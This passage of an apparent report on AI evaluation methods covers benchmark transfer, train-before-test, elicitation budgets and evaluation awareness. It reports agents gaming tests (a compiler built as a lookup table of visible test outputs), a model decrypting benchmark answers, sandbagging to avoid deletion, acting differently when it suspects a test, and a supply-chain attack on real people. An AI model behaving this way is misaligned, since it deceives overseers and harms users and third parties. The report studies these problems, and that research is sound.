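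Reinforcement learning on a model of that size is hard to complete in ten hours on one chip. Some of the tests would also require a second model to judge answers during training, and the chip has little room for one. Downloading a stronger model's worked answers and training the small model to imitate them, a method called *distillation*, is much easier. Success then depends heavily on finding the most recent strong model whose answers are available. Goel reports that the two best agents on the benchmark at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, took this approach in most runs.

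A company that needs a cheap model for a narrow job should also distil a stronger one, so distillation here is competent work. It is a shortcut only with respect to the larger claim, because a developer with the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, and an agent that relies on distillation could not help that developer move further ahead. Goel doesn't report how well the agents do without distillation. The designers could find out by rerunning the agents without access to stronger models' answers, and then publish both scores, one for each claim.

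### A research agent that rewrote itself

The best evidence that gains from optimisation can carry over to other tasks comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI. The researchers let an agent called AIDE rewrite the code of its own harness, but not the underlying model. Each rewritten version worked on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, with a fixed budget, and could see a public score for each task as it worked. The system kept a new version only if its average score on private data, which the version never saw, beat the previous best.

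Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own product, which people had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not been used to select rewrites. The table gives each result with its standard error, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Agent built by people |
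|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four tests, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. ALE-Bench was the only test on which it clearly beat the human-built agent. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could easily be due to chance, and the forecasting result comes from three runs on one task. The starting agent was also a pared-down version of an older one, which probably left some easy gains.

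The changes look general. The final agent keeps several approaches going instead of always refining the current best solution, and it reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. Either change would help with almost any long task. On ALE-Bench, the improvement also appeared when Srikanth and colleagues ran other models in the harness. On MLE-Bench with Claude Fable 5, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

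The private score affected which rewrites were kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, so a system that selected on that score might have kept them. Some were probably good changes that scored badly by chance, since the private score is noisy too, but others must have fitted the public data.

Optimisation also seems to have made the agent less prone to reward hacking. The agents wrote programs for graphics chips and measured how fast each one ran on its own. Srikanth and colleagues then put the programs into real training runs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a program had looked more than 2% faster but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. This happened in 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the starting agent, 12 (32%) for the final one and 15 for the agent built by people. A program can fail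 this test without any attempt to cheat, so the test really measures how often speed-ups fail to carry over to real use, which is what a buyer would care about.

The company, which sells the agent, tested only one of its three full runs on outside benchmarks. That run kept seven rewrites, while the other two kept two and four, so the higher number may have been luck.

### Transfer between Terminal-Bench tasks

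The results are less clear in the study in which GEPA wrote a 103-line prompt. Wang and colleagues compared three automatic methods of improving an agent that used GPT-5.5. Each method had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and on 10 other hard tasks with longer time limits. Each method then had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22.

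The transfer scores mix old and new tasks, but subtracting the results on the first 12 tasks gives the pass rates on the new tasks alone. Each agent tried every task twice.

| Method | 12 practised tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

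GEPA's agent got worse on new tasks, while the other two got better. But each figure for the new tasks comes from only 20 runs, so a difference of 15 points amounts to three runs, and two equally good agents could easily differ by that much. Wang and colleagues also work for RELAI, the company behind the method that did best overall.

The changes the methods made are again more informative than the scores. The other two methods made general changes, whereas GEPA's lessons were about particular tasks. Meta Harness made the agent better at noticing when a command had finished and at recovering from badly formed tool calls. RELAI-VCL made it check its work before declaring a task complete, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule filters out narrow tricks, because a change that helps one task without harming the others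 is more likely to be general. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the rule separately.

Wang and colleagues cite IFBench as an earlier case of poor transfer. It tests whether models can follow precise instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the length of an answer. Models trained on a small set of such instructions followed those well but new ones poorly, so the skill they had learned was narrower than following instructions in general.

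### Visible tests and hidden combinations

Transfer can fail even within a single task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents received a full specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

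Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and bigger programs. For each tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it produced looked up answers in this table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent kept the table because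 it scored higher on the visible tests.

Under the effort model, the real compiler would have beaten the table if hidden tests had carried slightly more weight than visible ones, because the table was 44 points ahead on visible tests and 43 behind on hidden ones. The search gave the hidden tests no weight. It was an AIDE search, like those in the self-improvement study. That study used private data to select between versions of the agent.

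Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. In a more typical case, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and they didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because a gap can appear without any gaming. If each feature works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a test of one feature passes 90% of the time and a test that needs three passes 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points. The database was unfinished and its visible score overstated how well it worked, but it was presumably still much better than the starter code.

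Showing agents more of the criteria had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but doesn't know what is wanted, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

### When the case for adaptation holds

Working to the criteria improves an agent when honest work is the easiest way to raise the score. Evaluators can make it so by giving enough weight to tests the agent cannot see and by blocking tricks that raise every result at once. The right weight for the hidden tests depends on the task, and was half that of the visible tests in the example with round numbers and about equal for the compiler. An evaluator who doesn't know how easy special-casing is should therefore err towards giving the hidden tests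 more weight, or give credit only for work that passes both sets.

The criteria also have to cover whatever users can't do without. In the syllabus example, pupils gained overall because they forgot little of what the test left out. An agent that learns to finish tasks faster by skipping security checks may become less useful overall, but a benchmark that ignores security will record only the increase in speed. A designer who can't test such a requirement can at least state it in the instructions and have people inspect a sample of the work.

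Any claim based on a score must also match what the criteria test. Copying the sorting network and distilling a stronger model are both good ways to do a job, and their scores mislead only when someone cites them as evidence of discovery or self-improvement. Narrowing such a claim is often easier than changing the test.

Researchers still have to measure how much of a benchmark gain carries over to new tasks. If an agent improves by 20 points on a benchmark and by 10 on new tasks of similar difficulty, half of the gain has transferred. Measuring this takes more runs than researchers usually make. With pass rates near 50% and independent runs, detecting a 10-point gain at two standard errors takes about 200 runs of each version of the agent, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues made on their new tasks.

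A gain that passes this check is real, but it can still make a ranking unfair. If one developer has prepared its model for a kind of task and another hasn't, their scores reflect preparation as well as ability. That is a reason to give all models the same training before comparing them.

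## Giving every system the same preparation before the test

Evaluators can give every model the same practice before the test, which makes the comparison fairer without stopping developers from practising for the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

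### Practice without test items

*Training on the test task* means using knowledge of an evaluation's tasks during training. It differs from contamination because the model need not see any test item. Qwen's developers, for example, mixed instructions and answers into the text for the first stage of training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores. Developers can also automate this choice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trains a program to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples, then keeps only the tenth of the text that the program scores highest.

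Agent developers do the same with whole tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training models to work at the command line, and checks them for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench. Such a check can find contamination, but it doesn't remove the advantage of practising the same kind of task.

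### Train-before-test

To remove this advantage, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues train a copy of each model on the same large set of practice examples, then test the copies. The method, now known as *train-before-test*, relies on diminishing returns, since a model already trained on many such examples gains little from more.

Suppose every 10,000 practice examples halve the gap between a model's score and the best score it could reach. Model A could reach 70% and has seen 30,000 examples, while Model B could reach 80% and has seen none. Without practice, each would score 40 points below its best.

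| Extra examples for each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| 20,000 | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| 50,000 | 69.8% | 78.8% |

The two models never have the same total practice, so the comparison becomes fair only when both have had so much that the difference hardly matters. Stopping at 10,000 examples would still rank the wrong model first.

The original study covered 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and two tests that were prominent at the time. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the formula

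$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $c$ marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same computing power. The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

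The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either test. Individual models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

To check the method, they used only older models and gave this practice to copies of some of them. The copies beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Giving both groups the same further training removed the lead, so the method can cancel an advantage known to come from practice.

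Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the lead on MMLU. Evaluators usually score two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which full answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on these sets. When the researchers presented the same questions with a list of lettered options, as in MMLU, a lead of similar size appeared. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. The newer models' lead apparently came from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from greater knowledge.

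The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 worked problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. The older models could catch up with enough practice, but this doesn't mean the newer models' lead was unreal. Someone who wanted help with arithmetic and couldn't train a model would still have been right to choose a newer one.

### Do different benchmarks agree?

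Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call what a model can do after such training its *potential*. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training a copy of each model for each benchmark. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 before training and 0.76 after, and rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Assuming no ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before training and 12% after.

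Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the training didn't create this agreement by making the models alike. Before any extra training, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text published after its release. For models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78.

The agreement may reflect differences in model size more than finer differences. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and most benchmarks will rank those two in the same order. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after training, and that factor rose with the computing power used to build the models. The ranking may therefore be less useful for choosing between two models of similar size than the average tau suggests.

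Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, models benchmarking as a game in which developers choose how much to train for the test. Under current practice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its choice. With equal preparation and some mild assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality. This is plausible, because private practice gains a developer little if every competitor will get the same practice before the test.

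### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

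Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one question and its answer. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model what an answer should look like. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, and the training rewards whichever answer is most common. If 20 of the 32 answers to a question are "42", those 20 earn the reward even if 42 is wrong. The evaluator does not use the answer key at this stage, so the training mainly makes the model more consistent.

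When models received the same preparation, the correlation between their rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that researchers had trained further for reasoning scored on average 27 points above the original. The difference almost vanished when Wang and Heckel prepared all of them in the same way, though one model, distilled from a stronger one, kept its lead.

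In one extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH500 and an improved version scored 50.0%. After the same preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The first pair of scores came from another paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the change. But a model can't learn to solve two fifths of these problems from one example and its own guesses, so the original model must have had most of that ability already.

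Wang and Heckel also checked that the models hadn't just adapted to the particular questions, by preparing them on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same on both halves. However, the single labelled example can be essential. Without it, one model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on a clinical test, because giving consistent answers was enough to earn the reward.

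In Wang and Heckel's comparison, the method took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, while ordinary training took 32 times as long. It doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look different, leaving no obvious majority answer. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on agents.

### Looking for the most a model can do

A buyer needs a fair comparison, but a government assessing whether a model could help someone attack a power station needs to know the most that anyone could get out of it. *Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists methods including better prompts, tool access, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to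 twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Weak elicitation gives false reassurance, because an attacker may put in more effort than the evaluator did. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker may need only one success, and the chance of getting at least one in ten independent attempts is 40% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher.

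Evaluators therefore want optimisation pressure in these assessments, although shortcuts and overfitting can still mislead them. AISI's protocol accordingly tells researchers to avoid leaks of test data. (Elicitation may also fail if a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test, which requires other methods.)

### Setting and reporting the effort

The size of the budget matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a hacking or programming task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models in the study could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million, they could complete 14-hour tasks at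 the same rate. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

Larger token budgets don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget evaluators typically use.

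| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because typical budgets were already large.

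The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. The models in this study could submit up to 999 answers, and on most benchmarks one correct answer was enough for full credit. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. Working with that feedback resembles hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. A patient who asks for medical advice can't check the answers this way, so a score achieved with feedback would be a poor guide to the quality of the advice the patient gets.

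McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple harness for every model and didn't tailor it to each benchmark. That makes the comparison fair, but as they point out, it doesn't guarantee that any model performed as well as it could. Assessing danger requires a second round in which specialists do whatever works best for a particular model, even if the scores are no longer comparable.

AISI now tests models with several token budgets and reports how reliability and the hardest task solved change with the number of tokens used. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, readers should treat it as a lower limit on what the model can do.

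The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests reporting the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds once in 50 attempts at $2 each, once in 4 at $10, and once in 3 at $40. Each success then costs $100, $40 and $120 respectively, so the $10 budget is the most economical. An attacker with plenty of money may still prefer the $40 budget. AISI therefore also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what people with different skills and resources could achieve. A large budget is affordable for a single run (AISI's 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average), but the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats.

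### Scoring adaptation itself

Some benchmarks measure how much an agent improves with practice. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 24 simulated business settings, such as a court office and a purchasing department, each with five training tasks and five held-out test tasks. The tasks depend on rules that each business has made up, so an agent can't know them in advance. An agent might learn from one training task which customers have priority and from another which are blacklisted, then need both rules for a test task, which it would fail if it had only memorised the training answers.

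The agent studies the training tasks and writes what it learns in a file. A new copy of the agent then reads the file and attempts the test tasks, which a program marks against fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues compared four conditions: no practice, seeing only the training questions, receiving scores for their own attempts over three rounds, and seeing the correct answers.

| Model | No practice | Questions only | Scores for attempts | Correct answers |
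|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 51.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

Every kind of practice helped every model on average, by between 2.6 and 16.4 points. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 7 points without practice to 18 when they practised with the correct answers. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, equal practice closed a gap that existed because some models had a head start. Here no model had seen the rules before, so the wider gap reflects how well each one learned. An ordinary benchmark would not have measured most of this difference.

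The models still had plenty of room to improve. People working with GPT-5.5, who had access to all the training materials and the programs that marked them, scored 91.6% on the test tasks. Given only the correct answers, Opus 4.8 closed about 40% of the gap between its starting score and 91.6%, and DeepSeek's model closed 11%.

The size of the gains partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a setting only if a trial agent scored about 40% to 60% without practice and improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after seeing the correct answers. They built the benchmark with GPT-5.5, so that model's 15-point gain is close to what the selection would produce. The differences between models and between kinds of practice are better evidence than the size of the gains.

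Practice sometimes made an agent worse. In the court office, the score of DeepSeek's model fell from 48.4% to 39.8% after it studied the correct answers, although it scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks. Several of the answers it studied didn't include certain fees, and the model wrongly generalised that the court never charged them. The fees depended on the jurisdiction and the state of the case.

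Zhou and colleagues also tried five ways of telling an agent to write its file. A single sentence asking it to summarise its experience worked at least as well as the more elaborate instructions in commercial tools. For GPT-5.5, the file also cut the cost of each test task by about a fifth, which roughly offset the cost of writing it.

### Objections and replies

Many users never train a model, so its potential matters little to them compared with how well it works today. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing both the ordinary score, for people who will use the model as it is, and the prepared score, for companies that plan to adapt one to their own work. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses train-before-test, is meant for those companies. The leaderboard's analogy is choosing between a weak student who crammed for an exam and a stronger one who didn't prepare.

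A more serious difficulty is that outsiders often can't train the leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the developers' fault, and that rankings based on potential would encourage them to allow outside training. But that doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 this month. GDPevo shows that evaluators can prepare closed models too, by giving each the same practice tasks and letting it keep notes. Nobody has shown that keeping notes removes a developer's head start as well as training does. An evaluator could test this by using both methods on a group of open-weight models and comparing the rankings.

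The same training may also work better for some models than for others. A learning rate that suits one model can damage another, so Zhang and colleagues tried three rates for each model and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They still think incomplete adaptation may explain some of the remaining disagreement between benchmarks. The risk is greater with methods that use less compute. The AI company Aleph Alpha trains only ten numerical vectors that precede each question and leaves the model unchanged. This takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. It may be enough to teach a format, but it probably can't make up for months of practice.

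Evaluators can test whether they have given the models enough preparation by plotting each model's score against the amount it received, much as AISI plots scores against tokens. If the curves have flattened and the ranking no longer changes, differences in earlier practice probably matter little. If one curve is still rising, evaluators should continue the training or report that the ranking is unsettled.

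For agents, the main obstacle is producing enough practice tasks. Zhang and colleagues ask designers to publish training data with every new benchmark, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for tasks that each need a working computer system. GDPevo's designers automated the work and produced 120 tasks in less than two days. Designers who can automate it too could publish half of their tasks for practice and hide the other half for the test.

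## Tests of how an agent behaves when it may know it is tested

Practice tasks help an evaluator measure what an agent can do, but they can spoil a test of what it tends to do. A benchmark that scores whether an agent can repair a login fault is a *capability test*. A *behaviour test* puts the agent in a situation where it could act well or badly. For example, the agent might find a colleague's password during the repair, and the grader would record whether it used the password to finish sooner.

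If an agent recognises a capability test and works harder, its score gets closer to the best it can do, which is what evaluators try to elicit anyway. Recognition is a bigger problem when the test is whether an agent will leave a password alone, which almost any agent is able to do. An agent that does so only during tests gets a perfect score, and the evaluator learns nothing about what it will do in real use.

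An agent that recognises a capability test can still spoil it by using that knowledge to find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers. An agent may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, mentions a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

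### Defeat devices

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test. During the test, the software adjusted the engine to emit less nitrogen oxide than it did on the road. The law calls such a component a *defeat device*. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to an AI system that meets three conditions. Some feature of the input must distinguish tests from real use, the system's behaviour must change with that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change must improve the result under test:

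$$E_{\text{test}}[\varphi]-E_{\text{use}}[\varphi]\ge\Delta>0$$

Here $\varphi$ is the test's stated measure of success and $\Delta$ is the size of the gap. The definition excludes a model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test and a model that does worse on some tasks only because they are unfamiliar.

The comparison fits behaviour tests well, but capability tests less well. Regulators care about a car's emissions in the laboratory only as a guide to its emissions on the road, and an agent's behaviour in a test likewise matters only as a guide to its behaviour in use. Ferrara counts contamination as a defeat device, but a model that has memorised a repair would also produce it for a customer who needed that repair. The score misleads because the test's tasks are unrepresentative, even if the model behaves no differently under test.

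Even for behaviour tests, the comparison has limits. Volkswagen's software switch was deliberate, so investigators could look for the code and for whoever ordered it. Ferrara points out that a model can acquire a similar switch in training without anyone intending it. There may also be no separate piece of code to find.

Checking how a model behaves in real use is also harder. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by measuring emissions on the road. This worked because a car produces exhaust whenever it runs. An agent may get a real opportunity to sabotage its employer's research only once in a million sessions, and nobody would want to create one. Evaluators therefore simulate such situations and need to know how convincing the simulations are.

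### How AISI measures evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how AISI measures it. They tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. A second model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's tools, in a harness that imitated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For comparison, they had records of AISI staff using the real Claude Code in their own work.

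A model may suspect a test because of the task or because of the environment. For example, a request to help change another model's values is unusual even if the files and tool outputs are realistic. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise the task in each real session, then ran those tasks in the simulation. This let them compare real sessions with simulations of the same tasks and with simulated opportunities for sabotage.

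They counted how often a model mentioned testing unprompted. They also showed it two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Finally, they loaded one transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in that session, and asked whether the session was an evaluation.

On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulated transcript 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own. A model could have got some answers right by recognising its own style, so the low accuracy is stronger evidence that the simulation was realistic. But every model judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Since the simulated environment was realistic, the tasks themselves must have made the scenarios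 seem like tests.

Souly and colleagues think a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models work with stakes as high as those in the tests. They also argue that the suspicion does little harm if the same tasks would cause it in real use.

Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason in writing, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Opus 4.5. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. IAPS cites later AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so anyone relying on the models' remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

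*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models and tests differ, but it means that AISI could rarely observe this model when it had no suspicion of being tested.

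### Noticing a test and acting differently

A rate of 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently under test, because that depends partly on how often it suspects a test in real use. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of tests, behaves well when it does, and misbehaves whenever it does not. It then misbehaves in 4% of tests. If it also suspects a test in 90% of real sessions, it misbehaves in 10% of them, so the test understates the problem by a factor of 2.5. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real sessions, it misbehaves in 99% of them, and the factor is about 25.

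An evaluator could look only at the runs in which the agent expressed no suspicion, but that would leave 40 of 1,000 runs. If none of the 40 contained misconduct, the true rate of misconduct could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs counted and none contained misconduct. The agent may also have noticed the test in some of the 40 without mentioning it.

A model can also notice a test and behave as usual, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice, and found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made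 the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

To find how awareness of a test affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what it measured moved the agents' success rate substantially in opposite directions.

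All six models in the study did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, the reverse of what a defeat device does. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures whether it finishes the job might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

The same distinction may explain a result for Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which the model was given a task with a planted shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed both that this was a test and what it measured, so the result is consistent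 with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with real flaws, so planted shortcuts may understate how often it uses real ones.

Earlier experiments also found that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and less common when they added it (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). OpenAI says that this awareness has already affected the results of behaviour tests on Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

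An agent can also behave very badly while believing that a situation isn't real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a mistaken belief cannot fully explain its conduct.

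Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

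### How training creates attention to the grader

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reason to attend to its grader, because the grader's scores determine which behaviour training strengthens. *Reward-seeking* is a model's tendency to form beliefs about what its grader rewards and to act on them. It differs from reward hacking, which may be a single learned trick, such as skipping difficult tests, that requires no notion of a grader. A reward-seeker may also behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

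Ordinary tests cannot distinguish this second kind of model from one that does what its developers intend, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

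The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They used opposing authorities because a single belief would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts writing it, it may just have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader's influence as

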